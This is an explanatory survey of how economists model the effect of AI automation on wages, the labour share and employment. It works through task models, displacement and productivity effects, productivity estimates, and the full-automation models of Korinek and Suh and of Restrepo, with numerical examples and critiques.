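# Mass poverty or mass abundance: how economists and forecasters have argued about the outcome of AI automation

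## The question and the economics needed to follow it

Automation means handing work from people to machines. Combine harvesters took over threshing from farm hands, and software took over most of what typists and travel agents once did. Artificial intelligence (AI) extends the process to writing, programming and research, and AI combined with capable robots might eventually extend it to all the work people are now paid to do. Economists and forecasters disagree about what would then happen to ordinary people. Some expect most people to become poor, others expect most to become rich, and many economists expect only a more disruptive version of the changes earlier machines caused.

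Some forecasters expect AI to leave people without income. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist with a Nobel Prize, says it will "make a few people much richer and most people poorer" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). In *AI must benefit everyone, not just a handful of billionaires*, the US senator Bernie Sanders (2025) likewise expects companies to wipe out tens of millions of decent jobs while the richest people gain.

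The best-known forecaster of plenty for all is Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and wants it to build robots by the million. At the White House on 29 September 2026, he predicted an "age of abundance" with a universal high income and better medical care for everyone. When a reporter objected that this would not help people without a job, Musk answered that jobs have always changed (Stanciuc, 2026, *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*). He had given a fuller answer in an April post, which Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that the federal government should send cheques to deal with the unemployment AI causes, and that prices will not rise because machines will produce goods faster than the money supply grows. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has also voiced support for a universal basic income, according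 to Semafor's *Elon Musk wants to give everyone "universal high income"*.

Musk and Sanders both expect AI to put large numbers of people out of work, but they disagree about whether those people will have anything to live on.

Academic economists have begun to work on the extreme case too. The organisers of a Stanford conference in September 2025 told participants to assume that very powerful AI exists and to work out what follows in their own fields. In their *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek call the assignment "deliberately ambitious and provocative".

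### Four outcomes that can move apart

Much of the public argument runs together four things.

The *real wage* is what an hour of work buys. The *labour share* is the fraction of an economy's income that goes to people for their work. The rest goes to the owners of land and *capital*, meaning the machines, buildings, software and computing hardware that firms use in production and can add to by investing. *Employment* is the number of people with jobs. Statisticians track it with the unemployment rate and the labour-force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. *Living standards* are what people can consume, whether they pay for it from wages, dividends, pensions or government cheques.

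A hypothetical economy has 100 workers and produces 100 units of goods a year, of which the workers get 60 and the owners 40. Measuring income in goods removes the effect of price changes. Machines then spread, and the labour share falls from 60% to 30%. How the workers fare depends on how much output grows.

| | Output | Labour share | Labour income | Owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 |
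| After, large gain in output | 300 | 30% | 90 | 210 |
| After, small gain in output | 150 | 30% | 45 | 105 |

The same fall in the labour share leaves workers as a group 50% richer in one case and 25% poorer in the other. They break even if output doubles. A falling labour share is therefore weak evidence that workers are getting poorer in absolute terms, but good evidence that they are falling behind owners, who gain in both cases.

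Employment can also fall while wages rise. If firms in the large-gain case keep only 50 of the 100 workers, those 50 share the 90 units and get 1.8 each, three times the old wage of 0.6, while the other 50 earn nothing. If the government then taxes 60 units away from the owners and shares them among the jobless, each jobless worker receives 1.2 units, twice the old wage, and the owners still have 150. This is a simplified version of Musk's forecast, and Sanders's is the same case without the tax.

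In the small-gain case, all 100 workers might keep their jobs, but each would still have lost a quarter of their pay. The unemployment rate would not reflect that loss.

### What sets the wage

In a competitive market the wage follows the *marginal product of labour*, meaning the extra output from one more hour of work. If one more hour of a baker's time produces $25 worth of bread and costs $20 in wages, the bakery gains $5 by buying the hour. Rival bakeries can make the same gain, so they bid up bakers' wages. As each bakery adds hours to the same ovens, each further hour adds a little less bread. The bidding stops when the wage for an hour equals the value of the bread it adds. Real employers often have some power to pay less than this, and unions and minimum wages tend to raise wages, but the main models in this dispute start from the competitive case.

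Pay depends on what the last hour of work adds, which people easily confuse with what the average hour produces. If the bakery installs a line that turns out ten times as much bread with a single attendant, output per worker becomes very high. But a second attendant would add almost nothing, so the bakery would pay almost nothing to get one. Higher productivity, in the everyday sense of output per worker, therefore does not by itself guarantee higher pay.

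Capital accumulation, the growth of the stock of machines and buildings, normally raises wages. With more ovens, an extra hour of baking produces more bread, so bakeries compete for bakers. The return on ovens falls at the same time, because a tenth oven adds little when there are only enough bakers for three. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) argues that workers have been scarce relative to machines over the past 200 years, so more machines made workers more valuable. This argument depends on ovens needing bakers. If an oven could run itself, another oven would produce more bread without raising the value of a baker's hour.

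Output can also grow without any more labour or capital. Economists measure this with *total factor productivity* (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined and the usual measure of technical progress. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that American business would have missed out on 87% of its TFP growth up to 2023 if no new tasks had been automated after 1950, even with machines and people improving at their actual rates. The figure is preliminary. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out which tasks firms automated in which year, a step they call "heroic".

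### The task model

The bakery story treats labour as a single input. Most recent work on AI uses the more detailed *task model*, in which an economy makes its output from many small tasks and either labour or capital does each one. Korinek and Suh take "teach theories of economics", an item from an official American list of what economists do, and break it into tasks such as planning a lecture, preparing slides, answering questions, reading the students' faces and grading problem sets. A machine might do the grading years before it can do the rest.

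The formula for combining the tasks has the name CES, for "constant elasticity of substitution". With n tasks of equal weight it reads:

Y = A × (y₁^r + y₂^r + … + yₙ^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is total output, y₁ to yₙ are the amounts of each task, and A is a general level of productivity. For each task i there is a second formula:

yᵢ = (output per machine × machines on task i) + (output per worker × workers on task i)

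The plus sign in the second line means that people and machines are perfect substitutes within any one task, so the whole task goes to whichever is cheaper per unit of work done, even if it is slower. If a machine costs $10 an hour and completes 5 units, each unit costs $2. A person who completes 8 units an hour at a wage of $20 is faster, but each unit costs $2.50, so the machine gets the task. At a wage of $15, each unit would cost about $1.88 and the person would get the task. Where a machine cannot do the task at all, its output per machine is zero and the task stays with people at any wage.

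The *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, firms use about σ% more of it relative to the other. When σ is below 1, use rises by less than the price falls, so the cheaper task takes up a shrinking share of total spending and the tasks that are still expensive take up a growing share. When σ is above 1, the cheaper task's share grows instead.

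Office computing is a case below 1. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) points out that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than people had in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive, because somebody still has to decide what to compute. Letters and e-mail are a case above 1. When e-mail became nearly free, people sent far more of it, and the total number of messages rose sharply even though letter delivery got no faster.

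The value of σ greatly affects how much automation raises output. Suppose there are two tasks, one unit of each, and machines increase the first a hundredfold. If σ is 2, output grows about thirtyfold. If σ is 0.5, it slightly less than doubles, and no further increase in the first task could raise it past double its starting level. The second task is then a *bottleneck*, a task that limits total output unless it expands too. Jones and Tonetti call such tasks "weak links".

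Jones and Tonetti set σ below 1, as do Korinek and Suh. This assumption is reasonable but not established. Jones and Tonetti cite Young's (2025) estimate of 0.4 to 0.5, but that is for aggregate capital and labour, and they explain that it differs from σ once firms can move tasks from people to machines.

Korinek and Suh's model can show wages rising and then falling while output keeps rising. In an example with one unit of labour, one unit of capital, σ at 0.5 and A at 1, output and the wage are both 1 before any automation. When machines can do 29% of the tasks, output is 1.7 and the wage peaks at about 1.46. At 50%, output is 2 and the wage is back to 1. Workers gain at first from cheaper machine work, then lose the whole gain as they crowd into the remaining tasks.

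With ten units of capital instead of one, and half the tasks still automated, the wage is 3.3. The extra machines work on the automated tasks, which makes the tasks done by people relatively scarce and raises the wage. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and capital accumulation. The race ends if machines can do every task. Output is then A × (capital + labour), so one more worker adds as much as one more machine, and the wage in this example returns to 1 however many machines there are.

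### What the forecasts turn on

Jones and Tonetti's model gives opposite outcomes depending on whether machines can do everything. Under *full automation*, where machines come to do all tasks, including physical ones, the labour share goes to zero. If people keep some set of tasks permanently, the capital share falls to zero instead, as Jones and Tonetti put it in a February 2026 presentation of the work. Korinek and Suh ask whether human tasks have a maximum complexity. The brain is finite, which suggests that they do. A society might also decide to reserve some tasks for people whatever machines can do. Korinek and Suh give priests and judges as examples.

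Income goes to the owners of scarce things, so the effect of automation on wages depends on what stays scarce. A human task that everything else depends on can command a high price. But according to a summary by Agrawal and colleagues, the economist Pascual Restrepo separates essential work from accessory work and shows labour's share of income approaching zero even where people retain some economic role. The bottleneck may also be minerals or other inputs that nobody can produce more of, in which case Korinek and Suh find that growth slows and wages do worse.

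The outcome also depends on who owns the machines. In the invented economy, the owners' income rose from 40 to 210. If everyone owned an equal share of the machines, people would have little reason to regret the fall in the labour share. Sanders's forecast assumes that a few people own them. Musk's cheques would require a government able and willing to tax those few or find the money elsewhere.

The last question is how fast the change will happen. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* traces the split between the people who build AI and the people who study labour markets to two disagreements, over how capable AI will become and how quickly it will spread through the economy. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, sorts the participants similarly. The "alarmed" expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar labour within roughly a decade, and the "patient" expect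 the change to take several decades. The "excited" disagree about the outcome rather than the speed, and think AI will create more work for people than it removes.

The speed of automation matters even to people who agree on its long-run outcome. Machines take time to build, and in one of Korinek and Suh's simulations a sudden burst of automation makes wages collapse, then rise again once the capital stock has caught up. Workers also take time to retrain. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, quoted in Transformer, worries that AI may end up "chasing everyone who's chasing jobs" by learning new skills faster than displaced workers can.

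## When machines take over some tasks: displacement, productivity and new work

As long as machines can do only some tasks, automation pushes wages down and up at the same time. Most work on AI now starts from the account of this developed by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. When a machine takes over a task, the people who did it lose that work (the *displacement effect*). The task also becomes cheaper, so the economy can produce more and demand rises for the work people still do (the *productivity effect*). Over longer periods, people also take on *new tasks* that nobody did before, such as servicing wind turbines.

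The average wage always equals the labour share times output per worker:

wage = labour share × (output ÷ workers)

Displacement lowers the labour share, and the productivity effect raises output per worker.

A hypothetical economy has six workers, eight machines and ten tasks. The elasticity of substitution σ is 1, which means that buyers always spend a tenth of their money on each task. The workers do six tasks, one worker on each, and the machines do four, two on each. Each worker and each machine produces one unit a year. Buyers therefore get two units from a machine task for the price of one unit from a human task. Then engineers find a way for the machines to do a fifth task.

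The five tasks left to people now bring in 50% of spending instead of 60%. If output stayed the same, the wage would fall by a sixth. But the machines do the new task more cheaply, and the worker who used to do it moves to the other five, so output rises. It rises by only 5%, so the wage still falls by about 12%. With forty machines instead of eight, machine work would cost a tenth as much as human work, and the same change would raise output by 23% and the wage by 3%. With about thirty machines, the two effects would cancel and the wage would stay the same.

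| Machines | Cost of machine work next to human work, before the change | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | half | +5% | −12% |
| 40 | a tenth | +23% | +3% |
| 8, growing to about 14 | half | +38% | +15% |

Acemoglu and Restrepo call a technology "so-so" if it displaces many workers but cuts costs only slightly. A self-service checkout is a plausible example. The shop needs fewer cashiers, but groceries hardly get cheaper, so shoppers have little extra money to spend on anybody else's work.

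The table's last row allows for investment. Automation raises the return on machines, so their owners build more of them. If they keep building until the return falls back to its original level, the wage ends up 15% above its old level, even though the machines were only twice as cheap. In this simple economy, a so-so technology lowers wages only until the capital stock catches up. This result assumes that workers are interchangeable, and a cashier who cannot do any of the five remaining tasks would not benefit from the higher wage.

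New tasks for people raise the labour share directly. If one of the machines' five tasks becomes obsolete and a new task that only people can do replaces it, people again have six of the ten tasks and the labour share returns to 60%.

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) treats AI as a separate kind of capital and derives a wage formula with one term for displacement and one for productivity. Displacement outweighs productivity only if firms can replace people with AI more easily than standard estimates suggest. Those estimates come from earlier machines, though, and an AI system that can do most of an office job may be much easier to substitute for workers than a robot arm was.

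### Where new work has come from

New tasks are the hardest part of this account to measure, because official statistics sort people into a few hundred broad occupations. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem by tracking new job titles in the United States between 1940 and 2018. Americans describe their jobs to the census in their own words, and clerks match the answers to an index of roughly 30,000 titles. When clerks repeatedly find a job that doesn't fit, their managers decide whether to add it. "Airplane designer" entered the index in 1950, "Artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "Sommelier" in 2010. Autor and colleagues identified new titles by comparing each edition of the index with the previous one and excluding titles that had only been reworded.

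By one estimate, about 60% of Americans with jobs in 2018 worked under titles the Census Bureau had added since 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% among production workers.

The estimate is rough. The bureau does not publish how many people hold each title, so Autor and colleagues assumed that if half of an occupation's titles are new, half of its workers do new work. Some of the new titles, such as sommelier in 2010, describe jobs that already existed but had become common enough to list. Because the bureau rarely deletes a title, the index cannot measure how much old work disappeared in the same years.

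To find out where the new titles came from, Autor and colleagues compared the text of American patents from 1920 to 2018 with descriptions of occupations. A patent could count as automation, augmentation or both. It counted as automation if its wording resembled the tasks workers carry out. For example, a 1976 patent for automatic mail processing matched mail handlers. It counted as augmentation if its wording resembled what an occupation produces, on the theory that such inventions make the workers' output better or more varied. A 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails, for instance, matched the group that includes nail technicians.

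An occupation with 10% more exposure to augmentation patents gained about 2.4% more new titles over a decade. Automation patents had no detectable effect on new titles, but they reduced employment in the occupations they matched. Because growing occupations might attract more patents, Autor and colleagues isolated the variation in patents that came from breakthrough inventions two decades earlier, and they found the same pattern. Occupations also gained more new titles when changes in the population's age structure increased demand for their work, and fewer when Chinese imports reduced it.

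In these data the new jobs came from other inventions and from growing demand, although people often credit automation itself. Nothing therefore guarantees that new jobs will keep pace with the ones automation destroys. The balance may have worsened after 1980, when automation patents eroded demand for workers more strongly than before but augmentation patents did not raise it more strongly. Autor and colleagues warn that their measures are too crude to settle this.

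Before 1980, many of the new jobs were middle-paid factory and office jobs. Since then, they have mostly been professional jobs or, for people without a college education, low-paid service jobs such as personal care.

If augmenting inventions create new work, then new work depends on which inventions firms fund. The Hamilton Project, an economic policy group in Washington, argues that leading firms expect to earn more from technology that automates expertise than from technology that creates new tasks. It adds that the AI field's ambition to build machines better than people at everything also draws investment toward automation.

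### Two estimates from the AI of 2023–24

The strength of AI's productivity effect depends on how much AI raises total factor productivity (TFP). Most of the early forecasts used a method that Haskel and Corrado call "task accounting". The results Haskel and Corrado cite range from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points of extra labour productivity growth a year. The lowest comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), which first circulated in 2024.

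Acemoglu used a version of Hulten's theorem, a result about how savings in one part of an economy add up. If a task accounts for 5% of all costs and becomes 15% cheaper, the economy frees 0.75% of its resources and can produce about 0.75% more. The rule is exact only for small changes. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, write out Acemoglu's calculation as a product of four numbers and then replace three of them:

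TFP gain over ten years = share of tasks exposed × share of those worth automating × labour cost saved × labour share

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI, as a share of GDP | 19.9% | 60% |
| Share of those where AI pays | 23% | 50% |
| Labour cost saved | 27% | 40% |
| Labour share in exposed tasks | 57% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gain per year, in percentage points | 0.07 | 0.68 |

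Acemoglu's 19.9% came from a study of which tasks language models could speed up considerably. The 23% came from a study of where computer vision, software that interprets images, would pay for itself at the prices of the time. He estimated the cost saving by averaging the results of two studies, one of customer service agents who used a chatbot and one of professionals who did writing tasks with ChatGPT.

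Aghion and Bunel made their largest change to the exposed share, which they tripled. They used a source based on the abilities that jobs require instead of the tasks that make up those jobs, and it showed far more overlap with AI. They doubled the share where AI is profitable because the price of computing had been falling by about 22% a year, and Acemoglu's figure was based on the assumption that it would stop falling. For the cost saving, they added an experiment in which programmers gained 56%, which Acemoglu had left out because the programming task was so narrow.

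The correction for falling costs is clearly right. The tripled exposure is harder to defend, because Aghion and Bunel then apply a 40% saving, measured in jobs that suited AI well, to half of a much wider range of work. They give a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year. They also tried assuming that AI will raise productivity as much as computers did in the United States after 1995 (0.8 points a year) or electricity did in Europe in the 1920s (1.3 points). This method shows how large the gain would be if AI matched those technologies, but gives no reason to expect that it will. *Miracle or Myth?*, a study from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, puts the gain at 0.25 to 0.6 points, between the two task-based estimates. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, the OECD's follow-up with newer adoption figures, gives 0.4 to 1.3 points of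 labour productivity in the most exposed countries.

Acemoglu's and Aghion and Bunel's numbers are now out of date, because later progress has changed three of the four inputs. Cost has changed the most. Yango cites an estimate by Korinek and McKelvey that American spending on AI computing grew by more than 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, while AI output, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000% a year. This implies that a given amount of AI output became roughly 90% cheaper each year, compared with 22% in Aghion and Bunel's calculation. Firms still have to pay to reorganise their work around AI, and that has not become cheaper nearly as fast.

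The labour cost saving has also changed. The early experiments measured people working with a chatbot or a code-completion tool. AI agents now finish long pieces of software work alone, and where that happens the saving is most of the labour cost, minus the cost of having someone check the work. Agents have also increased the share of tasks exposed to AI, at least for work done on a computer.

Once AI is cheap, the share of tasks exposed to it limits the productivity gain. By this formula, free AI that did every exposed task perfectly would raise TFP by about 11% with Acemoglu's exposure figure and 34% with Aghion and Bunel's. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how exposure is defined. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applies Acemoglu's framework to more recent studies and counts a job as exposed if generative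 AI could automate at least half of its activities.

The formula also omits some of AI's economic effects. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu claims to cover all of them after setting aside the channels that matter most. Aghion and Bunel identify one such channel, the automation of research, but they also leave it out of their own estimate. A TFP figure doesn't measure how many people AI displaces either. But a gain of only 0.7% in ten years could not offset much displacement, so AI would have been a so-so technology if Acemoglu's inputs had remained accurate.

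### The labour share that gives the highest wage

In the economy with forty machines, workers gained from a change that cut their share of income. Autor and Kausik (2026) argue in *Resolving the automation paradox* that rich countries are in the same position today.

Their proof starts from the formula for the wage. Write λ for the labour share, y for output per hour of work and k for capital per hour of work, so that the wage w is λ × y. Autor and Kausik assume constant returns to scale, meaning that twice the capital and twice the labour produce twice the output. Then y depends only on k and on λ, which stands for the technology in use. In logarithms:

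ln w = ln λ + ln y(k, λ)

A higher λ gives workers a larger slice of output. It can also make output smaller, because people are then doing work that machines would do more cheaply. The wage peaks where one more step up in λ gains workers exactly as much as it costs them:

1/λ + ∂ln y/∂λ = 0

The second term is the proportional change in output as λ rises. The condition depends only on λ and k, so the best labour share depends only on the amount of capital per hour of work. A further condition on the curve's shape rules out a second peak. In the ten-task economy, for example, a labour share of 60% was too low for the highest wage with eight machines and too high with forty.

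Autor and Kausik fitted a CES production function to data for the United States from 1954 to 2019, and for Japan and ten European countries from 1995 to about 2021, to find out which side of the peak each country is on. All twelve came out above it. In the United States, a 1% fall in the labour share (say from 60% to 59.4%) would raise the average wage by about 2.4%. They calculate that the falling labour share produced about 16% of American real wage growth over the period, and that TFP and capital accumulation produced most of the rest. In the other eleven countries the labour share rose slightly, which by the same method held wage growth back by about 6%.

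Autor and Kausik assume that markets are competitive and that labour's share of income falls because of new products, better processes or more capital. If it falls because firms have gained market power, they expect wages to fall too. Their result is about the average wage, so displaced workers could still suffer large losses. They also warn that the concentration of wealth could threaten democratic government.

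A more basic problem is that the estimates depend on the units used to measure capital. When σ is 1, close to the 0.92 that Autor and Kausik find for the United States, their production function becomes y = A × k^(1−λ), where A is TFP, and the wage peaks at λ = 1/ln k. If there is $200 of capital for each hour of work, ln k is 5.3 and the wage peaks at a labour share of 19%, far below that of any rich country. If the same capital is measured in thousands of dollars, k is 0.2, ln k is negative, and every cut in the labour share lowers the wage. The two versions could agree only if A changed along with λ, but Autor and Kausik hold A fixed.

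This does not affect the theorem, which shows only that the best labour share depends on k, not what that share is. The claim that twelve countries are above that share, and the 16% figure, need much better support before anyone relies on them.

### Whether bargaining power decides who gains

All these models assume that competition makes employers pay workers roughly what they add to output. The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning research group in Washington, starts from the opposite assumption in its March 2024 report, *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*. It blames slow wage growth on an extreme imbalance of power between employers and workers. According to the institute's material on the report, policy created this imbalance through the decline of unions, the erosion of the federal minimum wage and changed priorities in macroeconomic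 policy.

Economists Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute held to this view in a webinar two years later. According to the institute's summary (2026), technology mostly determines how fast the economy grows, and institutions determine who gets the gains. Their alarm about AI was "pretty low", and they wanted stronger unions, better social insurance and low unemployment more than any law specific to AI.

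A warehouse worker might add $30 of value an hour but earn $24 because there are few other employers nearby. A union or a higher minimum wage could raise the wage to $30 without making the work unprofitable. If a machine then reduces the value the worker adds to $20, the warehouse loses $4 an hour even at the old wage and will cut jobs, however strong the union is. But if the technology raises that value to $40, a worker with no bargaining power may see none of the increase. Bargaining power therefore matters most where competitive models predict that the value of labour will rise, and protects workers least where they predict that it will fall.

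The institute's stronger claim, that technology has had little to do with workers' troubles, fits badly with the patent evidence. Autor and colleagues found that total pay shrank in occupations exposed to automation and grew in those exposed to augmentation, even though both groups had the same federal minimum wage and labour law. But comparing occupations cannot show what stronger unions would have done for all of them.

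Power may also affect which machines firms install, a choice the models in this section mostly take as given. *Last Place in the AI-First Economy* (Mateescu, Nguyen and Pinto, 2026) describes the spread of AI as a series of deliberate economic decisions. Some American union contracts already contain clauses on new technology. Even in Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework, a union could in principle raise wages if it could veto a so-so technology while accepting one that cuts costs a great deal. The union would have to tell the two apart, and its members would have to accept the second kind even when some of them lose their jobs to it.

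The Economic Policy Institute webinar also considered the possibility that AI turns out not to be normal and does devalue labour on a large scale. In that case, according to its notes, the owners of AI and of the businesses it makes more productive benefit while everybody else loses. The notes give "Ownership has to be redistributed" as the remedy for that case, rather than bargaining.

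## When machines can do every task: what happens to wages and the labour share

Economists who have modelled full automation mostly expect the labour share to fall towards zero, but they disagree about wages. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages rise for a while and then collapse. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) finds that wages stay positive and that workers as a group earn more than before. These results differ less than they seem to, because they measure the change in wages from different starting points.

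Both assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can do all the work people can do. This includes physical work, so they also assume capable robots. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) expects such robots soon after AI masters mental work, partly because the AI could design them.

### Korinek and Suh's race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Walking over rough ground, which people find easy, takes far more computing than adding up a spreadsheet. In their model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises exponentially, as computing power has.

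New jobs have replaced lost ones in the past, but Korinek and Suh see new jobs as only recombining the same small tasks. Writing prompts for AI systems, in their view, combines old tasks like deciding what one wants, reading a text and judging it. Once machines can do all the small tasks, they can also do any new job made from them.

Workers can lose their wage advantage over machines well before machines can do every task. Suppose an economy has 100 workers and 1,000 machines, and a machine does as much as a worker in any task it can do. If all 1,100 were spread evenly across the tasks, the workers would cover about 9% of them. As long as more than 9% of tasks need people, workers are spread more thinly than machines, so the human tasks limit output and a worker earns more than a machine. Once that share falls below 9%, those tasks no longer keep everyone busy, and the spare workers have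 to compete with machines for other tasks. Because workers in this model are interchangeable, this competition lowers everyone's wage to what a machine earns, even for people doing tasks that no machine can do.

In general, labour stops being scarce when the share of tasks machines can do reaches

K ÷ (K + L)

where K is the number of machines and L the number of workers. The elasticity of substitution σ does not affect this threshold, but it does affect how suddenly wages fall on the way there. Korinek and Suh give an example with ten machines per worker and σ at 0.2, so that tasks are very poor substitutes for each other. Their formulas give these values, with the output of one worker without machines set to 1:

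| Tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | almost 100% |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
| 88% | 10.7 | 3.4 | 32% |
| 91% or more | 11 | 1 | 9% |

The wage falls by about 85% while machines take over only another 9% of tasks. A forecaster who tracked wages until machines did 82% of tasks would have seen only gains.

Investment can prevent this. With 2,000 machines instead of 1,000, the threshold would rise from 91% to 95%. Wages depend on whether the capital stock grows fast enough to keep the threshold above the share of tasks that are automated.

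If there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, automation can continue forever without machines taking over every task. If machines take over a fixed percentage of the remaining human tasks each year, then with the parameter values Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, wages grow faster as that percentage rises to 9%. Between 9% and 18%, wages still grow, but more slowly as the percentage rises, because investment cannot keep up with automation. Above 18%, wages collapse. Korinek and Suh state in their proposition that the labour share goes to one in the middle range. This looks like a slip, since wages there grow more slowly than output and the formula in the appendix gives zero.

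If human tasks do have a maximum complexity, machines reach it at some date, and wages collapse however much people save. Korinek and Suh simulate both possibilities, along with a mixture of the two:

| Scenario | What machines take over | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining human tasks each year | grows about 2% a year | rise roughly in line with output |
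| Baseline AGI | everything within 20 years | eventually grows 18% a year | rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | everything within 5 years | takes off sooner | collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | many tasks quickly, but never all | grows more slowly once the burst is over | collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

The simulations begin with a labour share of 66% and a wage of about 1.40, which collapses to 0.5, a fall of 64%. The years and growth rates are illustrations rather than forecasts. The 18%, for example, comes from assuming that a fully automatic machine produces half its own cost every year. The five- and twenty-year dates come from a remark Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023.

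A shortage of computing hardware would delay the effect on wages. Right after a breakthrough, firms know how to automate a set of tasks but lack the hardware, so people keep doing those tasks at the old wage. In Korinek and Suh's extension for this case, wages fall as firms install the hardware, then start rising again once the displaced workers have all moved to other tasks and the capital stock keeps growing.

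The model also treats workers as interchangeable, which leaves out a split that real workers might face. When Korinek and Suh let people differ in the most complex task they can do, a shrinking group at the top earns ever higher wages, while those whom machines have overtaken earn the same as a machine.

A government could protect wages by slowing automation. In the baseline AGI scenario, the policy that makes wages grow fastest leaves automation alone until year 14 and then slows it down. Wages keep growing exponentially, but the economy eventually gives up almost all the output it could have had. Workers could be better off if the government instead let automation continue, taxed the extra output and shared it out, provided it was able to collect the tax.

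### Restrepo's limit, where compute sets the wage

Restrepo starts from *compute*, the stock of computing resources available to run AI systems. For each kind of work, a machine would need a certain amount of compute to replace one person. That amount is infinite as long as nobody knows how to automate the work. AGI makes it finite for every kind of work, though it may still be too large for automation to be worthwhile. Restrepo treats the human touch in the same way. Making up for a therapist's warmth might take a great deal of compute, but enough compute could provide an untiring service that most patients would prefer. The other main assumption is that the stock of compute grows without limit.

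Restrepo discloses in the paper that he has been on the Economic Advisory Council of Anthropic, an AI company, since May 2025. Anyone can check the proofs, so the connection matters mainly for the choice of assumptions. One of them is unlimited growth in compute, which AI companies tend to like.

The paper distinguishes bottleneck work from *supplementary* work. Unless the amount of bottleneck work grows with the economy, its price rises without limit. Bottleneck work likely includes producing food and energy, moving goods, doing science and keeping order. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount as the economy grows without becoming extremely expensive. Restrepo suggests crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics as examples.

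Machines end up doing all the bottleneck work, possibly with some people working alongside them, because the number of people is fixed. If a bottleneck task were left to people alone, its output would stay the same while everything else grew, and its price would rise until using compute for it became profitable. The principle of comparative advantage, by which two countries gain from specialising even if one of them is better at everything, therefore does not lead to people specialising in some bottleneck tasks and leaving the others to AI.

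After that, output approaches

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the stock of compute, H is the compute it would take to replace all the human workers, and A is the output from one unit of compute. (Supplementary work that only people do adds a further amount, which stays bounded.) As in Korinek and Suh's model under full automation, people and machines simply add up, so more compute no longer makes a worker more valuable.

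A worker then earns the price of the compute that could do the same job. If replacing an architect for a year would take $80,000 worth of compute, the architect earns $80,000. With A and H both set to 1, the formula gives:

| Compute (Q) | Output | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 99 | 100 | 1 | 1% |

Workers can buy exactly as much in the last row as in the first, but their share falls from half to a hundredth because the owners of the extra compute receive everything it produces.

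People who do supplementary work that firms never automate earn less than it would cost to replace them with compute, because otherwise firms would automate the work. Restrepo thinks such work could provide stable and familiar jobs, but not rising pay.

Better algorithms do not necessarily hurt workers in this model. If the compute needed for every task halved, each unit of compute would produce twice as much, and wages would stay the same. If only the compute needed for bookkeeping halved, bookkeepers with no other skill would lose about half their pay. A worker's wage depends on how hard their work is for machines compared with other work.

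Restrepo compares brains with computers to show how small the labour share could become. A brain performs perhaps 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, and the world's computers perform about 10^21. Computers in the distant future might reach 10^54. By these figures, today's computers match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. Compute would have to grow at least 80,000-fold to equal eight billion people, and until then labour could keep most of the income. But the comparison may greatly overstate how much compute machines need because, as Korinek and Suh point out, a computer adds two numbers in a single operation, while a brain probably uses the equivalent of billions.

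How workers fare during the transition depends on what limits automation. If the algorithms exist but there isn't enough compute to run them widely, automation is gradual. Total wages rise throughout, although each group of workers has periods of falling pay as machines take over some of its tasks. If compute is plentiful but the algorithms don't exist yet, firms automate each task as soon as somebody works out how, and pay moves in jumps. Workers whose tasks can't yet be automated may earn a large premium for being scarce, but they lose it all at once when the last of those tasks is automated.

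The flat wage in the table also depends on the assumption that technology doesn't improve. Restrepo extends the model to let machines do scientific research, and their discoveries multiply the output of everything, including an hour of human work. If compute grows by 20% a year and discoveries become harder to make at a moderate rate (β = 2 in the paper), output grows by 30% a year and wages by 10%. The labour share still goes to zero, but pay doubles about every seven years. In Korinek and Suh's model, too, wages recover from their collapse if automation speeds up research enough.

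### Why wages collapse in one model and rise in the other

Restrepo proves that total wages after AGI are at least as high as before it. In the proof, a representative group of workers could move to a zone without AGI, produce things the old way and earn their old wages. In a competitive economy, no such move can raise total output, so they must already earn at least that much outside the zone.

But the economy "before AGI" in this proof has no compute and no automation. Today's workers earn more than they would without machines, and they could lose part of that extra income. In *Discussion*, a published comment on the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider a gain for workers "much less assured" when the starting point is today's partly automated economy.

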